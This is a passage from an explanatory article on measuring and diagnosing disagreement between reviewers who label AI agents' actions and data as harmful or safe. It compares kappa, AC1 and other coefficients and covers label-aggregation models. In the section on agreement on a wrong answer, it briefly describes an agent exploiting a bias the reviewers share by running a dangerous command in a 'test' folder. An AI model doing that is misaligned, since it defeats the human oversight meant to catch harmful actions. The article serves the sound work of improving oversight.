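Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that this correction is far too large. Reviewers know the answer to most cases and guess only on the rest, so only matches that involve a guess should count as chance. Nobody can observe how often reviewers guess, so Gwet estimates it from the balance of the labels, as 4q(1 − q), because frequent guessing would make the split more even if harm is rare. In the rare-harm set, the formula implies that at least one reviewer guessed in 26% of cases. A guess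 on a yes-or-no question matches the other reviewer's answer half the time, so 13% of all cases would match by chance.

A hypothetical pair of reviewers shows what is at stake. Suppose that a policy settles the right answer, that each reviewer finds it 95% of the time for harmful and harmless cases alike, and that their errors are independent. They agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases, however rare harm is. The other figures change:

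| Cases that are really harmful | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | "Harmful" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 95% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 68% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 50% |
| 2% | 90.5% | 0.25 | 0.89 | 28% |

The top and bottom rows closely match the two invented sets, so the same two people could have produced both sets. The best argument for AC1 is that kappa falls from 0.81 to 0.25 even though the reviewers are equally skilled in every row. A manager who compared teams by kappa could blame one of them just because it received safer cases.

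The last column is the best argument for kappa. When 2% of cases are harmful, a reviewer who is right 95% of the time makes so many mistakes on harmless cases that 72% of the "harmful" labels are wrong. A team training a monitor on those labels would need to know this, but AC1 rises as the share of wrong "harmful" labels grows.

Vach and Gerke explain why in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (2023). If two reviewers use the labels equally often and answer independently, they would disagree on a share 2q(1 − q) of cases. AC1 therefore subtracts this expected disagreement from the observed agreement, so for a fixed level of agreement it rises as one label becomes more dominant. Two reviewers who each called a random 7% of cases harmful would have a kappa of about 0 and an AC1 of about 0.85. The reviewers in the invented set, who read the cases, have an AC1 only slightly higher,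 at 0.89.

AC1 can be high even when two raters agree as little as their label rates allow. In Vach and Gerke's example, two raters each give the rarer label to 10% of cases but never to the same case. They agree on 80% of cases, the minimum possible at those rates, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76.

Gwet showed mathematically that AC1 comes closer than kappa to the true reliability when one label is rare. Vach and Gerke reply that this is unsurprising, because Gwet defined "true reliability" using the same model of guessing that AC1 is based on. Whether reviewers guess as if tossing a coin is an empirical question, and an unsure reviewer might well choose "safe" by habit.

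Gwet's own example of the paradox can also support kappa's low score. Two raters gave the same label to 94.4% of 125 people, yet the two-rater version of Fleiss' kappa was −0.03, which Gwet considers counterintuitive. AC1 for the same counts is 0.94. But one rater used the rare label twice and the other used it five times, never for the same person. If the rare label had been "harmful", the two wouldn't have agreed on a single harmful case.

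In oversight, the rare label is usually the one that matters, and a high AC1 is weak evidence that reviewers can recognise it. Kappa is safer than AC1 for judging a set of labels, but a low kappa doesn't prove that the reviewers are careless.

### Agreement on the harmful cases

The organisation can avoid part of this dispute by measuring agreement on each label separately. If h is the number of cases that both reviewers call harmful and d is the number on which they disagree, then

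agreement on "harmful" = 2h ÷ (2h + d)

If a "harmful" label is picked at random from either reviewer, the chance that the other reviewer gave that case the same label is 90/100 = 90% in the balanced set and 4/14 = 29% in the rare-harm set. For "safe" labels in the rare-harm set, the chance is 176/186 = 95%.

These two percentages are easier to act on than a coefficient. With 29% agreement on "harmful", the organisation might require a second reader before it stores that label. If 2% of cases are harmful and the hypothetical reviewers are right 95% of the time, a single reviewer's "harmful" label is right 28% of the time, while a "harmful" label that both reviewers give is right 88% of the time. However, requiring both to agree raises the share of harmful cases missed from 5% to nearly 10%.

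### Low kappa in recent AI datasets

The annotators for *SalamahBench* agreed on whether a response was safe in 85.8% of cases and on whether the model had refused in 90.8%, but kappa was lower for refusals (0.669) than for safety (0.714). They also agreed on which variety of Arabic a response used in 98.1% of cases, but kappa was only 0.419 because most responses were in Modern Standard Arabic. The choice of coefficient hardly mattered for safety, where the labels were better balanced and AC1 was 0.721, close to kappa.

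Kappa can fall while agreement rises. In Lee and Kim's check, the researcher and the AI classifier agreed on 82.8% of errors, with a kappa of 0.262. Leaving out one model, whose answers had often been cut off, raised agreement to 88.5% but lowered kappa to 0.194. The remaining errors were more alike, so the agreement expected by chance rose from 76.7% to 85.7%.

If one reviewer gives every case the same label, kappa is zero whatever the other reviewer does. Observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the share of cases to which the other reviewer gives that label, so their difference is zero. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), where two annotators checked the output of a system that finds reports of AI harm in social media comments. AC1 stayed high, but the labels give no evidence that the annotator who accepted every item would have rejected a bad one.

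If both reviewers use the same single label for every case, the formula for kappa becomes zero divided by zero. *Whose Safety?* (2026) had this problem when two AI models labelled a set of research papers that were all about race, and it correctly reports kappa as undefined. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) instead reports a kappa of 0.00 for a question on which the raters agreed about all 14 models. The formula can't produce that value, because with complete agreement kappa is 1 if the raters used more than one score and undefined if they used only one. A reader who took the 0.00 literally would think the raters agreed no more than expected by chance.

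In *TRACE*, Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) had three raters check the labels of faults that a program had inserted into records of simulated household tasks. The raters confirmed the label in 98.1% of 470 verdicts and rejected none. Raw agreement on cases that several raters saw was between 90% and 100%, but Fleiss' kappa was as low as 0.45 in one session. Zuniga and colleagues treat raw agreement as their main evidence and kappa as a conservative lower bound.

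Zuniga and colleagues' labels are probably right, because the program recorded each fault as it inserted it. But the raters saw the proposed label before they judged, and the team doesn't report planting any wrong labels for them to find. Raters who approved every label without reading would have agreed just as often. Including a few deliberately wrong labels, like the seeded cases in a catch-rate test, would have ruled this out.

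*RupeeBias* (2026), which tests the economic advice that language models give to people in India, replaced kappa with a coefficient called PABAK for a check of its translations. With k possible answers, PABAK is

(k·A − 1) ÷ (k − 1)

With two possible answers, PABAK is 2A − 1, which gives 0.80 for both invented sets. PABAK does not depend on how often reviewers use each label, so it avoids the sudden drop in kappa but adds no information to the percentage agreement.

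*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared the stage at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed in 7,763 commercial recommendations. The stages matched in 95.1% of cases, but about 96% of each company's failures came at the first stage, so chance alone would produce matches in 93.0%. The study reports a kappa of 0.29 and calls it more honest than the raw figure. Kappa is a reasonable choice here because the study tests whether the two companies' models fail alike on the same cases, and the raw figure is little evidence of that.

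If a report gives the counts, readers can calculate any of these coefficients themselves. Otherwise, it should give percentage agreement and kappa together, along with agreement on the rare label. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside alpha and kappa because nearly every answer to a question such as whether a model refused may be "no".

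### When the answers have an order

Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between "minor" and "moderate" harm as heavily as one between "none" and "severe". Weighted kappa gives each pair of answers a distance and compares the average distance between the reviewers with the average expected by chance:

weighted kappa = 1 − observed distance ÷ expected distance

On a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", linear weights put neighbouring answers 1 apart and opposite ends 4 apart. Quadratic weights square these distances, so opposite ends are 16 apart. The two can give quite different results, so a report should state which it used. Alpha handles order in the same way. The software package *krippendorffsalpha* includes several standard distances and lets users define their own, so an organisation could give extra weight to confusing a real breach with a false alarm.

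Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, measured agreement on the kind of comparison that developers use to train reward models. Two annotators compared the answers in each of 720 pairs from an Anthropic dataset. The annotators made the same choice for 59% of pairs, or 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either answer. On a five-point scale that included the strength of the preference, quadratic weighted kappa was 0.43.

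After Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the pairs on which the annotators were three or four points apart, kappa rose to 0.72. They consider the remaining data high quality. Removing the largest disagreements from any dataset raises its agreement, so the 0.72 doesn't show how reliably the same people would label new cases. An organisation that filters its data this way should also report the agreement from before the filtering.

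Weights can also hide disagreements that affect a decision. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, the raters' disagreements about ease of access were all between levels 2 and 3, and quadratic weighted kappa was very high, at 0.912. If a review desk used a similar scale for severity and paused every agent at level 3, any disagreement between levels 2 and 3 would be a disagreement about whether to pause. The desk should also convert the scores to "pause" or "don't pause" and measure agreement on that.

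Weighting does not solve the problem of rare labels either. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a weighted kappa of −0.11 for one set of ratings, even though exact agreement was 78.6% and raters' scores for the same item never differed by more than one point. Two raters would produce these figures if they gave 28 items the same score, except that one marked two items down by a point and the other did the same to four different items.

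### Intervals for agreement

All these coefficients depend on which cases are in the sample, and the bootstrap is a general way to estimate how much they would vary with different samples. A computer randomly draws as many cases as the original sample has, with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. Each case keeps all its labels. The computer recalculates the coefficient, including its chance agreement, and repeats the process at least 1,000 times. The range of the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

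For the balanced set, this gives a kappa between about 0.68 and 0.90. For the rare-harm set, the interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.55. This interval is wide because the reviewers agreed on "harmful" for only two cases, and about 13% of the resamples contain neither. Agreement on "harmful" could be anywhere from zero to almost 60%. AC1 has a much narrower interval, from about 0.81 to 0.95, because there are many safe cases, but this adds no information about the harmful ones.

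The accuracy of a bootstrap confidence interval depends on how the labels are resampled. Zapf and colleagues tested an older bootstrap for alpha that draws individual pairs of labels, not whole cases, and keeps the expected disagreement fixed. In simulations with 100 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 60% of the time. A standard formula for Fleiss' kappa also gave intervals that missed the true value too often. When whole cases were resampled, the intervals for both coefficients contained the true value close to 95% of the time, especially with 200 cases.

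If the organisation sampled common and rare cases separately, it should also resample them separately, as *Whose Safety?* did with 2,000 resamples. If several cases come from one incident, it should resample whole incidents, because reviewers may make the same judgment about all of them. The resulting interval accounts for chance in which cases were selected but not in which reviewers were, so a result from two reviewers may not hold for a third, however many cases the two have labelled.

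### Where 0.6 and 0.8 came from

Many studies describe a kappa above 0.6 as "substantial" and one above 0.8 as "almost perfect". These terms come from a 1977 paper by Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who also called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and up to 0.20 "slight". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline.

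A fixed kappa cut-off means different things for different mixes of cases. The hypothetical reviewers who are right 95% of the time would be rated "almost perfect" if half the cases were harmful, but only "fair" if 2% were. An organisation that required a kappa of 0.6 would accept them with the first mix and reject them with the second. It could also meet its own cut-off by adding harmful cases to the sample, even if the reviewers had not improved.

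The choice of coefficient can also change the description. In the invented rare-harm set, agreement is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, applied Landis and Koch's 1977 terms to AC1, and many others have done so since. Vach and Gerke object that Landis and Koch wrote the terms for kappa, and that AC1 is usually higher than kappa, often by a lot. *RupeeBias* also calls its PABAK values "almost perfect".

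Any cut-off for kappa should apply to the lower end of the interval, not to the estimate. The balanced set's estimated kappa is 0.80, with an interval that starts at 0.68, which is good evidence that the true kappa exceeds 0.6 but not that it reaches 0.8.

Geijer and colleagues warn that no coefficient translates directly into practical usefulness and that the same value may be sufficient for one purpose but not another. A kappa of 0.4 may be tolerable for a reward model that learns from many thousands of comparisons, if the errors are mostly random. The same kappa would be hard to defend if ending a training run depended on a single label. The organisation should decide in advance how many wrong "harmful" and wrong "safe" labels are acceptable for each use, and then compare the actual counts with those limits.

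### Agreement on a wrong answer

Reviewers who share a bias agree even when they are wrong, so a kappa of 1 doesn't show that their labels are right. An agent could exploit such a bias, for example by running a dangerous command in a folder named "test" if both reviewers assumed that anything there was safe.

In Anthropic's trial of permission prompts, 86.4% of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command. If all the commands were equally hard to recognise as dangerous, two random testers would agree on a command 77% of the time. In 98% of those cases, both would have approved it.

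AI labellers may make shared errors more common. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models agreed with each other more than human annotators did, and suggest that this may reflect bias and a lack of diversity among the models. If an organisation replaced one of two human reviewers with a second copy of its AI labeller, the two copies could agree nearly 100% of the time, but the second copy's labels would provide almost no independent check.

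## Finding out why reviewers disagree

An organisation can't work out how to respond to low agreement from the figure alone, because the cause may be a faulty button, a vague instruction, a missing log, a careless reviewer, a strict reviewer, or two people who want different things from an AI system.

It makes sense to check the causes in that order because the early ones take the least effort to test and fix, and they can easily be mistaken for the later ones. For example, a reviewer whose "safe" and "harmful" buttons are swapped may seem to have unusual values.

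### Errors in the record

Disagreements caused by the interface start on the day of a software update, occur on one screen layout, or depend on which answer appears on the left. Two reviewers who are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, with independent errors, agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. If the software stores one reviewer's answers the wrong way round, they agree in only 18%. When both labels are common, agreement that low is more likely to come from a technical fault than from a difference of opinion. To check, the organisation can show each reviewer about 20 of their stored labels beside the cases and ask whether these are the answers they meant to give.

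Without such a check, a rating entered by mistake can be taken for the reviewer's opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who rated the harmfulness of two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. The requests differed mainly in wording, but the person rated one 100 out of 100 and the other 0. The researchers conclude that the wording swayed the rater. However, a mistake in using the scale would have produced the same ratings, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out confusion about the scale in a similar pair of ratings.

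### Unclear questions and missing facts

Unclear instructions cause disagreement across the whole team, mostly on particular questions or kinds of case. If reviewers explain an unclear question in their own words, their explanations will differ. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each reviewer may apply their reading consistently, so showing them the same case twice wouldn't reveal the problem.

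Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend running a small pilot, then examining the disagreements to see whether clearer instructions would have settled them. They also warn against trying to define everything. As an example, they describe a study of television violence in which researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked hard to make their coders agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

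When context is missing, reviewers understand the question in the same way but assume different facts. For example, one reviewer of a command to delete remote branches may assume that the user owns them all, while another assumes that colleagues still need them. Asking reviewers to write down their assumptions will expose this. A stronger test is to show the full conversation for a random half of the cases. If, to use invented figures, two reviewers disagree on 30 of 100 cases without the conversation and on 12 of 100 with it, the difference is 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 29. Missing context would then explain part of the disagreement, but the 12 disagreements that remain would need another explanation.

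### The same dialogues in two formats

The form of a question can also affect which cases seem contentious. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this with the same 720 Anthropic dialogues they used to measure agreement, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Their 33 annotators, students in a graduate computer science course, chose the better of the two answers and, at a different time, rated each answer separately from 1 to 5.

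Agreement was similar in the two formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for separate ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. But the annotators disagreed about mostly different dialogues in each. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a case ambiguous if the two annotators were at least three points apart. The overlap between the two formats' ambiguous cases was 0.25, where 1 would mean the same cases and chance would give roughly 0.1 to 0.15.

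Individual annotators' preferences also changed with the format. A person's ratings matched their choice in the direct comparison only 60% of the time, counting ties as a separate choice. Two people who made the same direct comparison agreed almost as often (59%). Two judgments favored opposite answers less often when they came from one person (12%) than when they came from two people (19%).

No participant repeated the same format, so ordinary inconsistency rather than the format may explain some of these changes. The instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined, which probably lowered agreement. Even so, an organisation shouldn't conclude that a case is inherently contentious after asking about it in only one way.

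More labels didn't settle the ambiguous cases either. When Dsouza and Kovatchev pooled the answers from both formats, Krippendorff's alpha for those cases rose from −0.69 to −0.11, still slightly worse than chance. Disagreement between language models also poorly predicted which cases divided people, with an overlap below 0.07. The models had at most eight billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

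### Carelessness, strictness and values

A careless reviewer disagrees with all the other reviewers, on easy cases as well as hard ones, and in no consistent direction. Disagreement on hard cases alone is weak evidence of carelessness, so the organisation needs seeded cases or control questions with obvious answers to detect it. Kraus and Kroll excluded the answers of six of their 86 survey participants because they failed a control question.

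Reviewers can also label erratically when they have no opinion on the question. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person had given an identical exchange two scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view. These are the researchers' own judgments, based partly on what the exchange was about, so the proportions are rough. Even so, removing greetings from the queue would probably help more than retraining a reviewer who rates them inconsistently.

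When one reviewer is stricter than another, the stricter one does the flagging in most of their disagreements. Kraus and Kroll found this pattern in two classifiers that a technology company was considering for blocking unsuitable questions to an AI feature. The classifiers disagreed on 1,011 of 7,795 questions. One classifier flagged 988 of those, and the other flagged the remaining 23. If they had been equally strict, each would have flagged about half. McNemar's test, which compares the two counts, rules out chance as the explanation. The same test works for two human reviewers.

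The classifiers differed in more than strictness. The stricter one passed 23 of the 87 questions that the lenient one flagged. That wouldn't happen if both ranked the questions in the same order and differed only in their thresholds for flagging.

Different values are the most likely explanation for a disagreement when reviewers agree on the facts and on what the question means, give the same answers when asked again, and give reasons their colleagues can understand. Each reviewer's answers should also follow a consistent principle across cases. For example, if one reviewer objects to a deletion because it is irreversible and another accepts it, they should agree on an otherwise identical case in which a backup exists. An organisation can write such pairs of cases to test whether the stated principle explains the disagreement.

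Simple mistakes may account for only a small part of the disagreement in data for training language models. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites research on two preference datasets in which more than 30% of examples contained disagreement, and annotation error alone explained fewer than a quarter of these. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) lists causes such as the format of an answer, personal taste, and whether and how a model should refuse a request, so the remaining disagreements aren't all conflicts of value. A review team might need to preserve a disagreement about refusals but could settle one about bullet points with a style rule.

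### The Dawid–Skene model

Once an organisation has fixed the interface, the instructions and the context, it may want to combine the remaining labels, giving more weight to more accurate reviewers. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method in 1979. Their model assumes that each case has one true class, which nobody observes, and that each reviewer makes errors at constant rates.

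For a yes-or-no question, a reviewer's confusion matrix gives the probability of each answer when the case is truly harmful and when it is truly safe. A strict reviewer might label 98% of harmful cases "harmful" but also 20% of safe ones. The model can give that person's "safe" labels more weight than their "harmful" ones.

Neither the true classes nor the matrices are known at the start, so a computer estimates them alternately:

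1. Take the majority's label as the provisional class of each case.
2. From the provisional classes, calculate how common each class is and fill in each reviewer's confusion matrix.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each class for each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting each case in proportion to its probabilities, until the results stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that a case belongs to class k is proportional to

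pₖ × m₁(k) × m₂(k) × m₃(k) × …

Here pₖ is the share of all cases in class k, and m₁(k) is the probability of reviewer 1's label if the true class is k. The computer divides each product by the sum of the products for all classes.

In a hypothetical example, three reviewers each label the same 200 cases, half of them harmful. Reviewer A labels 95% of harmful cases and 95% of safe cases correctly, while B and C each label 70% of both kinds correctly. If their errors are independent, all three will on average agree on 94 cases, A will disagree with the other two on 22, B on 42 and C on 42. A majority vote would overrule A on those 22 cases, although A is right on about 17 of them.

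The computer doesn't know who is most accurate. Judged against the majority labels, A is right in 178 of the 200 cases, or 89%, and B and C are right in 158 each, or 79%. For a case that A calls harmful and the other two call safe, step 3 gives:

Harmful: 0.5 × 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.0196

Safe: 0.5 × 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.0343

The probability that the case is harmful is 0.0196/(0.0196 + 0.0343) = 36%, so B and C still prevail. But the next round raises it to 46%, and the one after that to just over 50%. After many more rounds it settles at 78%, and the estimated accuracies reach the true values of 95% and 70%.

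The agreement rates between pairs of reviewers make this possible. A agrees with B in 68% of cases and with C in 68%, but B and C agree in only 58%, which suggests that A is the most accurate. The majority vote labels about 89% of the 200 cases correctly, and the model labels 95% correctly. The model does no better than A's labels alone, but nobody knew at the start that A was the best reviewer. In a real sample of 200, the counts would differ somewhat from the expected ones, and the estimates could be far off.

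### When the model mistakes a view for an error

The Dawid–Skene model also assumes that reviewers' errors are independent given the true class. Suppose B and C learned the job from the same colleague and picked up the same blind spots. Each is still right 70% of the time and agrees with A in 68% of cases, but they now agree with each other in 90% of cases. The model would estimate from these figures that B and C are right about 95% of the time and A about 70%, when the true rates are the reverse.

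Subjective labels can violate both assumptions. There may be no single true class, and reviewers who share a view will disagree with the majority on the same cases. The model cannot represent a second legitimate answer, so it treats a minority's view as errors and gives those reviewers less weight.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, demonstrated this by simulating 150 annotators, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority with different views on some of the 500 items. Each item received five labels. As the share of contested items rose, majority voting, Dawid–Skene and three related models became less accurate about the minority's views but stayed accurate about the majority's. Ivey and colleagues warn that a team using such models could wrongly conclude that its annotators do poor work. At a review desk, a manager might then retrain or dismiss someone for holding an unpopular but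 defensible opinion.

The model remains useful when the question is factual, such as whether an agent reached the internet. It also suits cases that a settled policy covers, provided reviewers don't misunderstand the policy in the same way.

### Keeping more than one answer

The simplest alternative is to store every label and use the proportions. If three reviewers say "harmful" and two say "safe", the case is recorded as 60% harmful. But five labels give only a very rough estimate of how a larger group would divide, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 95%. Narrowing that to 10 percentage points either side takes nearly 100 labels per case, which a review desk could collect only for a few important, recurring types of case.

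A statistical model can reduce this burden by combining information from many cases. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys models that predict each person's label instead of a single true label. Some have a separate output for each person. Others represent each person by a set of numbers learned from their past labels, which works better when thousands of people have each labelled only a few cases. The most successful models use partial pooling, estimating each person's habits partly from their own labels and partly from the group's. Someone with few labels therefore gets an estimate close to the group's.

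The *NUTMEG* model keeps one answer for each group. It assumes that members of a group share a true label for each item, and that each member gives either that label or a careless one. In the simulation, it recovered most of the minority's views as well as the majority's. Its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that allows only one true label per item.

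Recovering a small group's views takes many more labels per item. When a group made up 30% of the annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its views with 92% accuracy. For a group of 10%, the same accuracy would have taken more than 15. With random assignment, five labels include nobody from the 10% group 59% of the time. Sending each case to members of both groups would therefore take fewer labels than random assignment.

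The groups also have to match the real divisions of opinion. On real data, models trained on *NUTMEG*'s labels predicted judgments of politeness better than models trained on majority labels, but for offensiveness the choice of labels made no significant difference. Xu and Jurgens warn that a group's average may not reflect the views of its individual members, and that a model can turn such averages into stereotypes. A team that oversees agents may do better to group reviewers by job or past answers than by age or gender.

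No model can recover a view that nobody in the sample holds. Xu and colleagues recommend defining the target population first and then recruiting by quotas, as survey researchers do. Kraus and Kroll recruited participants who resembled the users of the product they were testing. For an agent that deletes files, the organisation could also recruit the colleagues whose files are at risk, who may be less tolerant than users of a broad reading of "clean up". Choosing between these groups means deciding whose interests count, and collecting more labels won't settle that.

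### What filtering takes away

Organisations often deal with disagreement by removing people who seem unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues studied the effect on labels using *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people based in the United States rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each person and theme:

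inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme ÷ average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

The half of the raters with the higher ratios gave ratings 13.19 points lower on average than the other half. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the shift that filtering causes, but if both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

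The abstract also reports that filtering changes the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The simulation in an appendix repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with all raters, the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 prompts, and the less consistent half on 11. The appendix doesn't give the total number of prompts beside these counts. If the 18.6% refers to the 17 prompts, the total would be about 91. If it combines both counts, the total would be about 150, and removing the inconsistent raters would have changed the verdict on about 11% of prompts.

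The published counts therefore don't confirm the 18.6%. Removing a random half of the raters would also change some verdicts, because many prompts may be close to the dividing line. The simulation doesn't include this comparison, so it's unclear how many of the changes were due to inconsistency.

The ratio may also penalise careful judgment, because it doesn't compare a person's answers to the same prompt. In a hypothetical theme about self-harm, three prompts ask how to keep someone safe and two ask for dangerous methods. A person who rates the safety questions 10 and the others 90 has a high variance within the theme, while someone who rates all five 90 has none. If their ratings on other themes vary equally, the person who distinguished between the prompts will have the higher ratio, and a filter would remove that person first.

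Permissive raters were also more likely to have high ratios (the correlation between the ratio and a person's average harm rating was −0.65), so filtering would remove much of the permissive side of a disagreement along with any noise. A monitor trained on the remaining labels would probably raise more flags. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so there is no sign that the filter would mainly exclude one social group. They leave open whether filtering improves the trained model.

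It would be safer to remove reviewers only for repeated failures on cases with clear answers, and to compare the labels before and after. The organisation should also repeatedly remove the same number of reviewers at random, to see how much the labels change just from having fewer reviewers. If the filtered labels are stricter than those from nearly all of the random removals, the filter has changed the standard of harm as well as the amount of noise.

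### Acting on the diagnosis

Each cause calls for a different action, and the organisation can check whether the action worked:

| Cause | Action | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Recording error | Repair the interface and correct the stored labels | Reviewers confirm that the record matches what they meant |
| Unclear instructions | Rewrite the question and relabel the affected cases | Reviewers explain the question in the same way |
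| Missing context | Add the log or conversation that reviewers lacked | Reviewers stop assuming different facts |
| Inattention | Retrain the reviewer or reduce the workload | Fewer errors on cases with clear answers |
| Different strictness | Agree on borderline examples and retrain with them | Remaining disagreements run in both directions |
| Different values | Adjudicate, preserve both answers, or do both | Decisions follow one policy, and the record still shows who dissented |

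Rewriting a question may change its meaning, so each label should include the version of the question the reviewer answered. Telling a lenient reviewer to match the others will raise agreement even if the lenient standard was better, so someone has to decide what the standard should be before retraining reviewers to apply it.

In adjudication, a person with the authority to set policy reads the case and both reviewers' reasons, then decides. A review desk needs this when it has to act, because it can't both pause an agent and let it run. The decision settles what the organisation will do, but it doesn't make the other answer a mistake.

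Xu and colleagues suggest courts as a model, because judges issue one binding ruling by majority vote and put dissenting opinions on record. A review desk could likewise pause the agent and store both labels with the reviewers' reasons. If the policy on deletions later changes, the desk can find the old cases it would now decide differently without rereading them all.

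## Checking a reviewer's answers against their own past answers

Two reviewers may label a case differently because one of them would have answered differently on another day. To find out how often this happens, an organisation has to show reviewers the same cases again. Intra-annotator agreement is how consistently a reviewer labels the same cases on two occasions. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes it as a measure of what Krippendorff called stability, and points out that people who are inconsistent with themselves will also agree less with each other and with any fixed standard.

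### Keeping the first answer

Two answers are comparable only if the organisation knows what the reviewer saw each time. In the branch-deletion case, someone who first saw only the command and later sees the whole conversation is judging different evidence. The record should therefore contain an exact copy of the case as it appeared on the screen, including any monitor's score or suggested label. It also needs these other details:

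| What to record | Why the comparison needs it |
|---|---|
| Case and context, exactly as shown | New evidence can change an answer |
| Version of the question and instructions | So can a new rule |
| The answer, with any reason given at the time | People remember their own answers badly |
| When the reviewer opened and answered the case | Shows the gap between readings, and hurried answers |
| Place in the session, and which of two answers was on the left | Fatigue and a habit of picking one side both affect answers |
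| Every later correction, with its date, author and reason | Separates the reviewer's answer from the organisation's decision |

Review times are easier to log during the work than to reconstruct afterward. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) estimated the time per text from the intervals between submissions, and had to discard intervals under one minute or over 20 minutes as probable skips or breaks. Timestamps can also reveal unexpected patterns in agreement. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), kappa between annotators was 0.98 for tweets they had labelled within a minute of each other, but 33 points lower for tweets labelled more than a day apart. Later batches had longer gaps, so the delay itself may not be the cause.

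The software should save each correction as a new entry and keep the earlier answer. If a supervisor changes a reviewer's "harmful" to "safe" and the software overwrites the original, a later comparison will measure whether the reviewer agrees with the supervisor.

A reviewer may not notice that the stored answer isn't the one they gave. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. In four trials each, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as their choice. They didn't report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. The page showed one answer without its letter, which made the swap harder to notice than it would be with the full case on screen. Even so, asking reviewers to confirm their stored labels is a weak test for recording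 errors. It would be safer to have them answer again before they see the old label.

### Choosing and disguising the repeats

A hidden repeat is a case shown again to the same reviewer without notice. The organisation should draw repeats at random from all the closed cases the reviewer has labelled, because rechecking only the "harmful" labels can give a false impression of change.

In an invented example, a reviewer labels 1,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful, and makes random errors on 10% of the harmful cases and 10% of the safe ones. The reviewer labels 180 cases "harmful", 90 correctly and 90 wrongly. On a second reading, 90 of those 180 would become "safe" and 90 of the 820 "safe" cases would become "harmful", so the reviewer's standard hasn't changed. An auditor who repeated only the 180 "harmful" cases would miss the second group of changes and might conclude that the reviewer had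 become lenient.

Each repeated case needs a new identifier and a place among ordinary cases. When reviewers choose the better of two answers, the organisation can also swap the answers' positions, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did when it repeated pairs of responses after a substantial delay. A reviewer who always picks the left answer would seem perfectly consistent if the order stayed the same, but would contradict every earlier choice if it were reversed. Reversing a random half of the repeats therefore shows how much position affects the reviewer's choices.

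Changes to the case itself are riskier. A new file name might make a command harder to recognise, but it might also change how dangerous the command is. Reviewers will remember some cases anyway, such as an agent that deleted a colleague's work. An "I have seen this before" button lets the organisation calculate agreement with and without recognised cases. It should report both figures, because removing every recognised case would leave mostly unremarkable ones.

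Repeats should come from closed cases because the second answer must not release or block anything. If that answer suggests the original decision was a serious mistake, another person should look at the case. As with seeded cases, reviewers should know that some cases are repeats, but not which ones.

The organisation counts each kind of change between the two answers, such as "safe" to "harmful", and calculates the share of labels that stayed the same, with an uncertainty interval. Kappa can correct for chance agreement, as it does when comparing two people. On an ordered scale, the size of the change matters too. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. This is a loose standard, because two ratings picked at random from such a scale are within one point of each other 52% of the time. The same annotators agreed only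 modestly with each other about how similar two responses were overall (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.373).

### How long to wait

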